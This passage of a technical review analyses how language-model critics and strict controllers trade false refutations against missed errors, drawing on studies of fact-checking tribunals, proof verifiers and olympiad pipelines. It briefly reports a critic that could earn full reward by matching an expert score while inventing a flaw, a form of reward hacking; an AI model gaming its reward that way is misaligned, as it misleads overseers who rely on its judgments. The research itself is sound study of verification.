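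α is the share of correct answers that the critic refutes, which is easily confused with the share of refutations that are false. In one test by Yue and Qu, GPT-5.4 judged proposed answers to geometry problems, and 78.4% of its high-confidence refutations were right. They conclude that it falsely refuted about a fifth of correct answers. But the remaining 21.6% is a share of refutations, so α could be much higher or lower.

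### Prover-verifier deliberation

Sedoc and colleagues modelled their system on interactive proofs, with a prover as the proposer and a verifier as the critic. The prover picks an answer to a multiple-choice question, then writes a one-sentence claim, three to five sub-claims that the verifier can check separately, and a short argument. The verifier sees this material but not the prover's private reasoning.

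In each round, the verifier does one of three things:

- It accepts if every sub-claim is specific, checkable and consistent with the others.
- It rejects if it finds a clear flaw.
- Otherwise it challenges the sub-claim that it considers weakest, and the prover has to defend that sub-claim or change its answer.

An attempt that reaches twelve verifier turns without acceptance counts as a rejection. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. Even a change from a wrong answer to a right one counts as a sign of doubt. The other answers could go to a stronger model or a person, although the experiments did not include that step.

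The table shows results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. α and β are calculated from the reported percentages, with every withheld answer counted as refuted.

| Prover and verifier | Coverage | Right among released | Right among withheld | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, one call | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% | 33% | 48% |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | 16% | 52% |
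| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, challenge first | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% | 27% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | 46% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5-pro, with retries | 75% | 97.3% | 80.0% | 22% | 29% |

The two Haiku rows come closest to isolating strictness. With the challenge-first prompt, which makes Haiku pose at least one challenge before it can accept, coverage fell to 65% and the share of released answers that were right rose to 89.9%. The system released 13 wrong answers instead of 24 and withheld 42 right answers instead of 24. In the bell-curve model, the centres of the two groups would be 0.95 standard deviations apart with the ordinary prompt and 1.08 with the challenge-first prompt. Most of the change is therefore a move along the curve, though the extra questioning may also have improved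 discrimination slightly.

Using one model for both roles gave worse discrimination. When Sonnet judged its own answers, it withheld more right answers and released more wrong ones than the challenge-first version of Haiku did. Sonnet was required to pose at least one challenge in this setup, and it accepted every answer without that requirement.

Gemini Flash-Lite withheld 78 of 187 right answers (42%) and 8 of 11 wrong ones (73%), which doesn't support Sedoc and colleagues' claim that it rejected both at roughly the same rate. Of the 86 answers it withheld, 90.7% were right, mainly because Gemini 3.1 Pro made so few mistakes. With GPT-5.5-pro as verifier, α was about half as large and β about the same. This suggests that GPT-5.5-pro was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but this version also allowed up to six attempts and used about 29 model calls per question instead of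 4. Both values of β also rest on very few wrong answers.

GPT-5.4-mini came closest to declining almost everything. In chemistry, it let the system release answers to only 15 of 93 questions. All 15 were right, which the paper presents as a success, but the system also withheld 42 of the 57 right answers, so α was 74%. In physics, the same two models withheld only 23 of 82 right answers, or 28%, a difference that is lost when α is reported as a single figure for the whole benchmark.

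A simpler method did better than the challenge-first version. When Sonnet answered each question eight times and the system released only unanimous answers, coverage was 72% and 91.5% of the released answers were right. This took eight calls per question, compared with about six. Deliberation caught some errors that agreement missed. The samples agreed on a wrong answer to 12 questions, and the verifier's process withheld an answer on 8 of them, but it also withheld an answer on 27 questions where the unanimous answer was right.

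### When the critic knows too little

Results on the harder benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, depended on how capable the models were. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, 59.0% of the released answers were right, compared with 31.0% of the withheld ones. With Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only 4.3 points.

With Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the gap reversed, and only 15.2% of the released answers were right, compared with 22.3% of the withheld ones. Haiku's process withheld about 77% of right answers and only 67% of wrong ones, which places it below the diagonal on the ROC plot.

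Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged answers on topics it vaguely recognized and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They also describe the collapse of the gap as a warning sign that requires no known answers. This is wrong, because calculating the gap requires knowing which answers are right. Without labelled questions, an operator would see only that coverage was 31%, which could also result from a careful critic facing hard questions.

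Missing knowledge can also make a critic too harsh. Kim and colleagues tested their citation checkers on papers from 2024 and 2025, published after many of the models' training data ended. GPT-5.1 flagged 75.9% of the valid references, up from 41.1% on older papers. Eight of the twelve models had false alarm rates of about 60% or more. These models tended to treat unfamiliar papers as fake, whereas Haiku seems to have treated an unfamiliar argument as sound. So missing knowledge weakens discrimination, and whether the critic becomes too harsh or too lenient depends on what it does when it can't tell.

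Looking up the missing facts helps only if the critic interprets the results correctly. With database access, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 99.0% of bad references, but its false alarm rate was about 3.4 times as high as without access. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match, even though no database covers every paper and a real paper is often missing from one.

### Critics that pass too much

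The debate results mentioned earlier suggest that many critics are too lenient. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a model proposed an answer and then, as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, both of which have answers that a program can check. The table gives error rates calculated from the reported shares.

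| Model | Task | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 3% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programming | 4% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | 5% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 16% | 37% |

All but one of the critics missed a larger share of the wrong answers than they refuted of the right answers. The reverse was true only of the olympiad critic that Tanveer built from the proposer's own model.

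Other results also differ on which error rate is higher. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, reports a language model that passed 33.6% of wrong answers and refuted 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It also reports a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but refuted 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, so they may have been easier to catch than natural mistakes.

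*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 cases in which its proof checker, GPT-OSS-120B, disagreed with GPT-5.4. The checker was wrong in 13 of them, accepting 10 proofs that left out an important step and rejecting 3 acceptable ones. Most of the incomplete proofs used an approach that could plausibly have worked, which may be why they looked convincing. The sample excludes errors that both models made.

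*ReFlect* (2026) reports much higher rates of missed refutation, between 76% and 98%, for nine ways of checking answers on 300 long reasoning problems. These figures are hard to interpret as values of β, because one of the nine used the known answers and should have caught nearly every mistake.

A single system can make both errors. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that entered a competition on ten unpublished research problems in mathematics. The author and the critic were both GPT-5.5-Pro. The critic normally had the history of earlier drafts, but a fresh copy without that history also had to approve a proof before the system would accept the problem as solved.

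On one problem, the critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim its cited references did not support, but the human referees rejected it. On another, the critic rejected the proof at every stage, but the system submitted it anyway, and the referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions. A strict controller would have withheld that second proof, leaving five acceptable solutions instead of six.

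On a third problem, the critic that remembered earlier drafts accepted seven versions of an incomplete proof, while fresh copies of the same model rejected all seven. The conversation history had apparently made the critic more lenient.

A critic's approval is therefore limited evidence that an answer is right. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist's account of using one model to attack another's proofs, points out that if the proposer and critic both accept the same false lemma, no amount of criticism by that critic will expose it.

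### Why critics make each error

Rewarding a critic only for refutations, as in the speculative essay of May 2026, makes it too strict unless false refutations carry a penalty. Suppose the critic gains 1 point for refuting a wrong answer, loses k points for refuting a right one, and gets nothing for passing an answer. Refuting then raises its expected score only when the probability that the answer is wrong exceeds k/(1 + k), which is 50% when k is 1 and 80% when k is 4.

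A critic can also falsely refute a right answer when it re-solves the problem instead of checking the solution. In the geometry test with GPT-5.4, the critic saw the problem and the proposed number but not the derivation. As Yue and Qu point out, it effectively had to solve the problem again, and any mistake in its own solution could lead it to refute a right answer. It did worst on problems where only one of the proposer's 16 attempts had reached the right number. On those problems, the right answer won only 35.3% of comparisons with a wrong one.

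When the critic is shown the derivation, it judges the reasoning as well as the final number. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 read 195 derivations that ended in the right number and refuted 181 of them. It also refuted all 195 derivations that ended in a wrong number. Judged by final answers, α was 93%. But human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked, 8 of them refutations, so many of the right numbers probably came from invalid reasoning. Refuting such a derivation is correct if the system releases a proof, but counts as a false refutation if it releases only a number. About 12% of all refutations concerned facts about the diagram that the written description did not settle, so some may have been false by either standard.

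Critics can also apply the wrong standard to a sound argument. *Theorist Toolbox* lists mismatched conventions and demands for unnecessary generality among its examples of false alarms. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, two of the three false rejections came from a checker that objected when a proof used a similar argument several times.

In the debate study, the critic most often missed refutations because it accepted the proposer's framing. On a puzzle, for example, it would check whether the answer followed from the proposer's rule, but not whether the rule was right. This appeared in 85 to 100% of the missed refutations reviewed. False refutations on programming problems usually happened because the critic traced the code incorrectly and then defended the resulting objection. Such mistakes were rarer on the puzzles, perhaps because the worked examples make a false objection easier to expose.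 Claude Opus identified these causes by reading the transcripts, and no person checked its labels, so the percentages are approximate.

### From CriticGPT to executable checks

In 2024, OpenAI described CriticGPT, a model trained to point out bugs in code. Its critiques helped people find real bugs, but it also invented some, and it tended to invent more as it found more real ones.

More recent work tries to make each objection easier to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends letting critics agree, and rewarding them for specific tests that could prove an answer wrong, such as an input on which a program fails, rather than for disagreement in general. The models in its programming tests still falsely refuted 4% to 16% of right answers.

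A model can also write a program that does the checking. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests such programs on examples of good and bad work by AI agents. Programs that rejected every example for their task, good or bad, produced 88 to 96% of all false rejections, depending on which model wrote the programs. In another batch of 222 programs, about a third rejected everything.

An average α is misleading for a collection like this because the errors come mainly from a group of useless checks rather than from slight excess strictness in all of them. Running each check on one answer known to be good would expose the ones that reject everything. A strict controller that required even one of those checks to pass would never release an answer to the task.

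## How a strict controller compounds the critic's errors

The error rates so far are for one verdict on one answer, but a strict controller often requires several verdicts. It may run the same critic repeatedly, use critics that look for different faults, or check each claim in a long answer separately. It withholds the answer if any check refutes it, so a correct answer becomes less likely to get through as the number of checks grows.

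### Requiring several passes

Suppose the controller requires k passes and the checks make their errors independently. A right answer passes one check with probability 1 − α, so it survives all k with probability (1 − α)^k. A wrong answer survives with probability β^k. The formulas for one critic become

coverage = π(1 − α)^k + (1 − π)β^k

selective risk = (1 − π)β^k / coverage

The table gives the results for a proposer that is right 80% of the time and a critic with α of 10% and β of 30%.

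| k | Right answers that survive | Wrong answers that survive | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 78% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 81% | 9% | 67% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 73% | 2.7% | 59% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.2% | 47% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.0006% | 28% | almost zero |

With three checks instead of one, the controller stops about 5 more wrong answers per hundred questions but also withholds another 14 right ones. Increasing the checks from three to ten stops the remaining 0.5 wrong answers per hundred and withholds another 30 right ones.

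*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states the same result in terms of odds. Each pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − α)/β. In this example the factor is 3, so the odds start at 4 to 1 and rise to 12 to 1 after one pass, 36 to 1 after two and 108 to 1 after three. The operator can therefore make the risk as low as they like with any critic that passes right answers more often than wrong ones, and the number of checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the target odds.

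Aksu's description of this as reliability at logarithmic cost applies only to the number of checks per answer. The total work also depends on how many right answers survive. With α of 50% and β of 5%, requiring three passes multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by 1,000, but only one right answer in eight passes all three checks.

Long answers have the same problem when the critic checks each claim. If all 20 claims in an answer are right and α is 5% per claim, the answer passes with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. For 90% of such answers to pass, α would have to be about 0.5% per claim.

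Checking 20 claims once each also brings less benefit than checking one answer 20 times, because if exactly one claim is wrong, only one of the 20 checks can detect it. With β of 30%, the flawed answer passes all 20 checks 11% of the time (0.95^19 × 0.3), compared with 36% for an answer with no faults. The ratio of the second figure to the first is (1 − α)/β, the same as for a single check. The controller still has to run the other 19 checks, because any claim could be the wrong one, but their false alarms greatly reduce coverage.

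### When the checks miss the same errors

Independence is a strong assumption, especially when the same model does all the checking. If every check misses the same 30% of wrong answers and catches the rest, while false refutations stay independent, then β^k in the formulas becomes β. Extra checks then don't stop any more wrong answers.

| k | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 7.7% |
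| 3 | 64% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 53% | 11.3% |
| 10 | 34% | 17.7% |

With ten checks, the system declines about two thirds of questions, and the answers it releases are more than twice as likely to be wrong as with one check. Each added check removes only correct answers from those released, so with enough checks almost every released answer would be wrong.

If all ten checks make the same false refutations but miss wrong answers independently, coverage is 72% and there is almost no risk. If both errors repeat exactly, the second to tenth checks change nothing. Extra checks therefore help if they catch wrong answers that earlier ones missed, but any new false refutations make the result worse. The harmful combination, repeated misses with varying false refutations, is plausible when a single model is run many times, because another run won't supply a fact missing from the model but may raise a spurious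 objection that earlier runs didn't.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found a result between these extremes. They tested critics on 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. GPT-5-mini, checking each proof once, had an α of 8% and a β of about 34% (calculated from the reported scores). They then had it check the whole proof, each half and each quarter, up to seven checks in all, and reject the proof as soon as any check found a flaw. This raised α to 15% and lowered β to 18%.

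Seven independent checks with the original rates would have raised α to 45% and lowered β below 0.1%. The comparison is rough because most of the seven checks read only part of the proof, but it suggests that the checks often make the same errors, of both kinds. In the bell-curve model used earlier, the extra checks widened the gap between the centres of right and wrong answers from about 1.8 to 1.9 standard deviations, so they mostly increased strictness and only slightly improved discrimination.

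The true α may be lower than the measured one, because the human grades contained mistakes. Huang and colleagues reviewed 50 cases in which Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini objected to a proof that had been graded as correct. In 27 of them, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed. Another 15 objections concerned minor faults, and only 8 were baseless. Of 20 objections by the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were baseless. Rejecting a proof after any objection therefore makes more sense with a strong critic than with a weak one.

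### Retrying until something passes

A controller can also do the reverse: recheck a refuted answer and release it as soon as it passes once. With up to k independent checks, the system releases a right answer with probability 1 − α^k and a wrong one with probability 1 − (1 − β)^k. This nearly eliminates false refutations but lets missed refutations accumulate. In the same example, up to three checks give 93% coverage and 14% risk. Up to ten give 99% coverage and 19.5% risk, almost the 20% the system would have without a critic.

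Asking the proposer for a new answer after each refutation can be less harmful than rechecking the same answer. If the proposer has an 80% chance of being right on every question, and each attempt is independent, retrying raises coverage towards 100% and leaves the risk at 7.7%. But if it always solves the same 80% of questions and never solves the others, the critic may accept another wrong answer each time the proposer retries a question it can't solve. The figures are then the same as for rechecking one answer.

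Requiring several passes on each attempt can control this. Suppose that the proposer never solves 20% of the questions, and the controller allows ten attempts but requires five passes on any one of them. If misses are independent, coverage is 80% and risk is 0.6%. If instead 30% of wrong answers escape every check, the proposer almost always produces one of them within ten attempts at a question it can't solve, so coverage rises to 99% and risk to 19.5%.

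Qu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Propose, Don't Judge*, studied this problem in finance. Their proposers suggest investment factors, which are rules for ranking stocks by expected return. A proposer that sees each verdict and submits another variant will eventually get one accepted by luck. Their strict "referee" is a fixed statistical test that uses only market data generated after a factor is submitted. Its threshold for admission also depends on every candidate ever submitted, so extra attempts don't make it easier for a useless factor to be accepted.

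On ten years of Chinese stock data, this referee admitted 11.7 false factors per run (factors whose later returns were too weak to cover trading costs). Three looser tests modelled on common practice admitted 37 to 78 when a language model proposed the factors. When only returns after admission were counted, which is fairer to tests that admit factors early, the looser tests still made 2.6 to 4.9 times as many false admissions as the strict referee. But the strict referee took about 500 trading days to approve a genuine factor, and the portfolio of approved factors earned less for its risk than a portfolio built without the test. The language model's training data may also have included some of the years tested.

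### The Tribunal fact-checking study

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, compared a strict controller with simpler methods on the same evidence. They used 300 real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. The reference verdicts were "supported" and "refuted" for 105 claims each, and "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence" for 45 each. Here "refuted" is a verdict on the claim, not a critic's refutation of a proposed answer.

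For each claim, every method received the same packet of passages, usually eight. Some were the fact-checkers' notes on that claim and others were notes on unrelated claims. No method could search for more. The simplest method was a single judge, which called a language model once to get one of the four verdicts.

The alternative, called the Tribunal, had four roles. An advocate looked for the strongest case the evidence allowed, and a challenger looked for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Both could propose findings for or against the claim, with quotations. An auditor, acting as the critic, then judged what each quotation established without seeing who had proposed it or which side it was meant to support. A fourth role wrote an explanation but did not influence the verdict.

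Ordinary code was the controller. It admitted a finding only if

- the finding had at least one quotation that appeared word for word in the cited passage,
- the auditor's reading matched the proposer's,
- the auditor confirmed that the quotations covered the whole claim and concerned the same subject, period and quantity, and
- the inference satisfied further rules, such as those for comparing numbers.

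The code returned "supported" or "refuted" if all the admitted findings pointed the same way, and "conflicting" if they pointed both ways. It abstained if no finding was admitted. One admitted finding was enough for a verdict, even if others failed. The code was strict because each finding had to meet many conditions to be admitted.

The table gives the main results. A definite verdict is any verdict except "not enough information". The last column also includes correct verdicts of "not enough information", and an abstention by the Tribunal counts as that verdict.

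| Method | Definite verdicts | Share of these correct | Correct out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, single judge | 203 | 75% | 186 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, vote of five | 212 | 77% | 196 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, Tribunal | 166 | 78% | 164 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, single judge | 146 | 81% | 156 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, Tribunal | 153 | 79% | 156 |
| Gemma 4 31B, single judge | 159 | 76% | 157 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B, single judge | 79 | 72% | 99 |

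With the 9B model in every role, the Tribunal was 7.3 percentage points less accurate than the single judge (95% interval 2.0 to 12.7). It did slightly better on the 166 claims it decided, getting 130 right to the judge's 121. But it abstained on 132 claims, and abstaining was correct on only 34 of them, while the judge was right on 63. Two hearings failed to finish.

This scoring penalizes an unnecessary abstention as much as a wrong verdict. The judge gave 153 right and 50 wrong definite verdicts, while the Tribunal gave 130 right and 36 wrong. The Tribunal therefore gave up 23 right verdicts to avoid 14 wrong ones. That could be a good trade for a user who cares much more about errors than about unnecessary abstentions, but the risk is still far from the near-zero level expected from independent checks.

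Asking the same judge five times was a better use of the computing power. The judge read the passages in a different order each time, and the controller took the majority verdict. This method used slightly more text than the Tribunal and got 196 claims right.

#### Why the Tribunal abstained

The advocate and challenger proposed 388 findings in the 9B hearings, and the controller admitted 208. In 129 of the 180 it rejected, the auditor judged that the quotation supported neither side, and in 27 the auditor read the quotation the opposite way from the proposer. The auditor and proposer agreed on the other 24, but a rule in the code blocked them.

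One claim was that "tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP". The evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and three of the single judges correctly returned "refuted". In the hearing with the 27B model, both proposers quoted the three figures and the auditor agreed, listing the period as 2017 to 2020. But the controller required the claim to state the period of any numerical comparison, and this claim gave none, so all six versions of the Tribunal abstained. A mistaken rule in code is a shared error that can't be removed by changing the models or running them again.

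The controller also almost never returned "conflicting", because that verdict required the auditor to accept findings on both sides. This happened in only 2 of the 958 definite verdicts across all versions. No version got any of the 45 conflicting claims right, while the 9B judge got 7. This limited the Tribunal to about 255 correct verdicts, even if it had judged every other claim correctly. The limit would matter less on the original dataset, which has a much smaller share of conflicting claims than the sample.

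#### Larger models and shared errors

Larger judges abstained more often. The 27B judge returned "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B judge. One claim was that a court had jailed two named men for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage described the crime and the sentence but omitted the names. The 9B judge accepted it as sufficient, but the 27B and Gemma judges did not. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger models arguably followed it more literally than the fact-checkers had.

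This result doesn't show that larger models are generally worse judges. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt using the 9B model, compressed all the models to run on one machine, and switched off their reasoning output. A prompt written for the 27B model might have moved it to a better operating point.

How strict the Tribunal was depended largely on how strict its auditor was. The 27B auditor admitted 68 supporting findings from the 9B proposers, while the 9B auditor admitted 106 from the same proposers. Versions with the same auditor but different proposers reached the same outcome on 85 to 95% of claims, compared with only 72 to 75% for versions with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes.

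Choosing an auditor from another model family did not make errors more independent. The study measured overlap on a scale where 0 means that two judges' errors coincide as often as their accuracies predict and 1 means that they err on exactly the same claims. The Gemma judge and the 27B Qwen judge scored 0.78, while the two sizes of Qwen scored 0.52. On the 124 claims that both Gemma and the 27B Qwen got wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict 115 times. A difference in model family is therefore weak evidence that two critics will catch different errors.

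#### Replacing the judge's verdict and withholding the evidence

The Tribunal was more useful when the system could still give an answer after the Tribunal abstained. In the *replacement* arrangement, the Tribunal's definite verdicts replaced the judge's, and the judge's verdict stood whenever the Tribunal abstained. With the 9B judge, the system then got 195 claims right instead of 186, almost the same as the vote of five. The gain was 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0 to 6.

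A Tribunal with 27B proposers and the 9B auditor raised the 27B judge's score by 10 points, but only to 186, the same as the 9B judge alone. In each version, the Tribunal's replacements also overturned 6 to 8 of the judge's correct verdicts, or about 4 to 5% of them.

In another test, the packets contained only notes on unrelated claims, so abstaining was usually correct. The 9B judge gave a definite verdict on 43 of 300 claims and the 9B Tribunal on 38, a difference too small to be meaningful. With a 27B auditor, the Tribunal's count fell to 25, and the 27B judge alone decided 21.

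One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage about an unrelated news story mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted the passage as evidence against the claim, and the 9B auditor agreed. The quotation was genuine and the readings matched, so the controller returned "refuted". Most verdicts in this test matched the reference verdict, either because some passages happened to be relevant or because the models used what they already knew. But the vegan case shows that a finding can pass every check when the proposer and critic make the same mistake.

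### Whether strictness pays in proof search

Mathematical proof search is a better setting for a strict controller because the system can produce another proof when the critic rejects one. A false refutation then wastes computing time but doesn't necessarily leave the user without an answer.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system whose controller accepts a solution only if it passes five checks in a row. The same language model writes the solution and checks it step by step. The critic separates critical errors from gaps in justification, and an optional review deletes mistaken objections before the solution goes back for revision. If α, the chance that the critic rejects a right solution, were 10% at each check and errors were independent, the controller would accept a right solution only 59% of the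 time on the first try, but the system can run the whole process many times.

This system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with any of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 (83%, although the paper gives 85.7%). When each model produced 32 solutions and chose the best itself, it scored between 21% and 38%. In an independent evaluation on a 2025 competition for university students, the system scored 94.5% with Gemini, while Gemini alone scored 57.7%.

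These gains come from the whole process, which includes revision and much more computation, so they don't show how much the five-pass rule contributed. Huang and Yang did not measure α or β. They observed that the critic seldom missed critical errors but sometimes objected to steps mathematicians would consider obvious. They repeated the check at the point of acceptance because they wanted to catch every issue.

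*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a much stricter test. Its system starts with 64 proofs of a problem and checks each one 64 times. In each round, it keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and generates 512 revised ones. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. If the critic's errors were independent, a correct proof would pass all 64 checks with probability 53% at an α of 1%, but only 4% at an α of 5%. Such a test is practical only if the critic almost never objects to a finished proof or the search produces many chances to pass.

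The system fully solved five of six IMO 2025 problems, four of six from the 2024 Chinese olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. All 20 solutions passed all 64 checks. On the other four problems, the model typically identified the real flaws in its own work. A strict controller would therefore have released 20 of the 24 solutions, with few or no errors among them. In the study, however, experts graded the highest-scoring proof for every problem, including those where no proof had passed.

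#### Checking the critic

Shao and colleagues also trained a second critic to check the first. They had initially rewarded the first critic for giving a proof the same score as an expert: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor faults and 0 for a seriously flawed one. The critic could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing a flaw. The second critic checks whether each stated flaw exists and justifies the score, and the first critic's reward now depends on this check as well as on matching the expert's score.

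On held-out proofs, this raised the average quality of the critic's explanations from 0.85 to 0.96, although the second critic itself gave these ratings. The accuracy of the scores did not change, so there is no evidence that α or β fell. Better explanations could still help a proposer revise a proof.

#### Aletheia and other research-level systems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is a mathematical research agent based on its Gemini Deep Think model. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), it repeatedly generates, verifies and revises proofs written in ordinary language. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) adds that Aletheia can search the web to confirm that a theorem exists and use other programs to check calculations. With these tools, its checks can use information that another run of the same model wouldn't provide.

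*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that Aletheia solved four open problems without human help in a study of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On First Proof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished work, a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's answers. Selective risk also depends on how many wrong proofs Aletheia released, which these totals don't show.

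*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes two Aletheia proofs for the seventh First Proof problem, one valid and one with a well-hidden fatal error. GPT-5.4 had trouble stating that error precisely. It could also object that the proof assumed certain groups were linear, which isn't true in general but is an accepted convention for this problem. The evaluators had to add the convention to the text before testing whether the critic could find the real flaw. Without that addition, a strict controller might withhold the flawed proof for an invalid reason and then withhold a valid one for the same reason.

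The critic in *QED* (2026), an open-source proof system tested on 18 research projects, accepted only 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the evaluators found no errors in those 17. The paper calls this a false positive rate of 0 out of 17, but it measures selective risk, not β. With no errors in 17 independent proofs, the true risk could still be as high as 16% at the 95% confidence level. The count can't be used to estimate α either, because α depends on how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

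The evidence favours strict checking in proof search, at least when a developer can make many attempts. Huang and colleagues give the most direct support, reporting that their reject-on-any-flaw method improved both accuracy and efficiency in a system for solving hard contest problems. Developers can also adjust the number of checks. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) accepts a proof only if all k runs accept it, and varies k to produce a range of operating points. Another run can add an objection to a proof but never remove one, so raising k never lowers α or raises β.

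### Softer release rules

A controller can run several checks without requiring a pass on every one. The table compares different rules for five checks in the earlier example, where π is 80%, α is 10% and β is 30%. The last two columns assume that all the checks miss the same wrong answers but that their false refutations are still independent.

| Passes required out of five | Coverage, independent misses | Risk, independent misses | Coverage, shared misses | Risk, shared misses |
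|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 17.2% | 86% | 7.0% |
| 3 (majority) | 83% | 4.0% | 85% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 74% | 0.8% | 79% | 7.5% |
| 5 (strict) | 47% | 0.1% | 53% | 11.3% |

If misses are independent, tolerating one objection raises coverage from 47% to 74% and keeps risk below 1%. If misses are shared, the strict rule is worse than the others on both coverage and risk. A developer who doesn't know how much errors overlap would often do better to tolerate one objection than none.

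#### Majority voting

Majority voting protects right answers from an occasional spurious objection, but it also discards correct objections that are rare. Suppose that a critic notices a subtle flaw in only 20% of its runs. In five runs, it has a 67% chance of noticing the flaw at least once but only a 6% chance of noticing it at least three times, as a majority requires. This may explain why Huang and colleagues found that a majority vote barely improved proof checking, however many runs they added, while rejecting after any objection kept improving it.

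Voting worked better in the Tribunal study because each of the five runs chose an answer instead of looking for a flaw that most runs would miss. The gain was still only 3.3 percentage points.

#### Weighted scores

A weighted rule can account for how informative each verdict is. In the running example, a pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 3, and a refutation multiplies them by α/(1 − β), which is 1/7. An answer that starts at odds of 4 to 1 and receives four passes and one refutation ends at about 46 to 1, so it is very probably right. With three passes and two refutations, the odds are only about 2 to 1.

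A strict controller in effect gives a refutation infinite weight. This is correct only if α is zero, as it is for the kernel of a proof assistant. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If they are correlated, five passes deserve less weight. Shao and colleagues avoid estimating these weights by averaging the 64 scores, but they use the average to choose which proofs to revise and still require a perfect record to stop early.

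#### Confirming objections

Another option is to count a refutation only after other critics confirm it. Shao and colleagues do this when labelling proofs for training. They ask several checkers whether each flaw is real and keep the objection if a majority agree. They give a proof the lowest score that any analysis assigned it, but only if enough of the analyses with that score are confirmed. If no objection survives, they label the proof correct. They discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

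Suppose, for example, that three checkers review each objection, and each checker upholds 20% of false objections and 90% of real ones. A majority would uphold about 10% of the false objections and 97% of the real ones. This would cut the critic's α from 10% to 1% and raise its β only from 30% to 32%. Under a strict controller, a right answer would then survive ten checks 90% of the time instead of 35%. The gain would be smaller if the checkers tended to believe the same false objections as the critic.

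#### Separating missing evidence from contradiction

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) breaks a scientific claim or question into conditions and marks some of them as critical. A small language model decides whether the evidence supports each condition, contradicts it or does neither. For scientific claims, the controller returns "supports" only if the evidence supports every critical condition. For medical research questions, it returns "yes" if the evidence supports at least one critical condition and contradicts none.

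Suppose that a right answer has five critical conditions, and for each one, independently, the critic finds support 90% of the time, nothing 9% of the time and a false contradiction 1% of the time. The strict rule, which requires support for all five, accepts the answer 59% of the time. The softer rule, which requires support for at least one and no contradictions, accepts it about 95% of the time. But the softer rule also accepts a wrong answer if the evidence supports one condition and doesn't mention the false one.

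In both versions, a contradiction produces a negative verdict rather than an abstention, so false contradictions compound into wrong answers. If a true claim had 20 critical conditions and the critic falsely contradicted each one 1% of the time, the controller would reject the claim as false 18% of the time. Abdaljalil and colleagues assume that wrongly rejecting a true claim is worse than abstaining but not as bad as endorsing an unsupported claim. Under that assumption, abstaining after a single doubtful contradiction could be better.

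#### Deleting only the refuted claim

For a long answer, the controller could delete the claims that the critic refutes and release the rest. Suppose an answer contains 18 right claims and 2 wrong ones, and the critic refutes 5% of right claims (α) and fails to refute 30% of wrong ones (β). A strict controller would release the answer only 4% of the time, with both errors still in it. Deletion would leave about 17 right claims and 0.6 wrong ones on average, so around 3% of the remaining claims would be wrong, but the answer would still have a 51% chance of containing at least one error.

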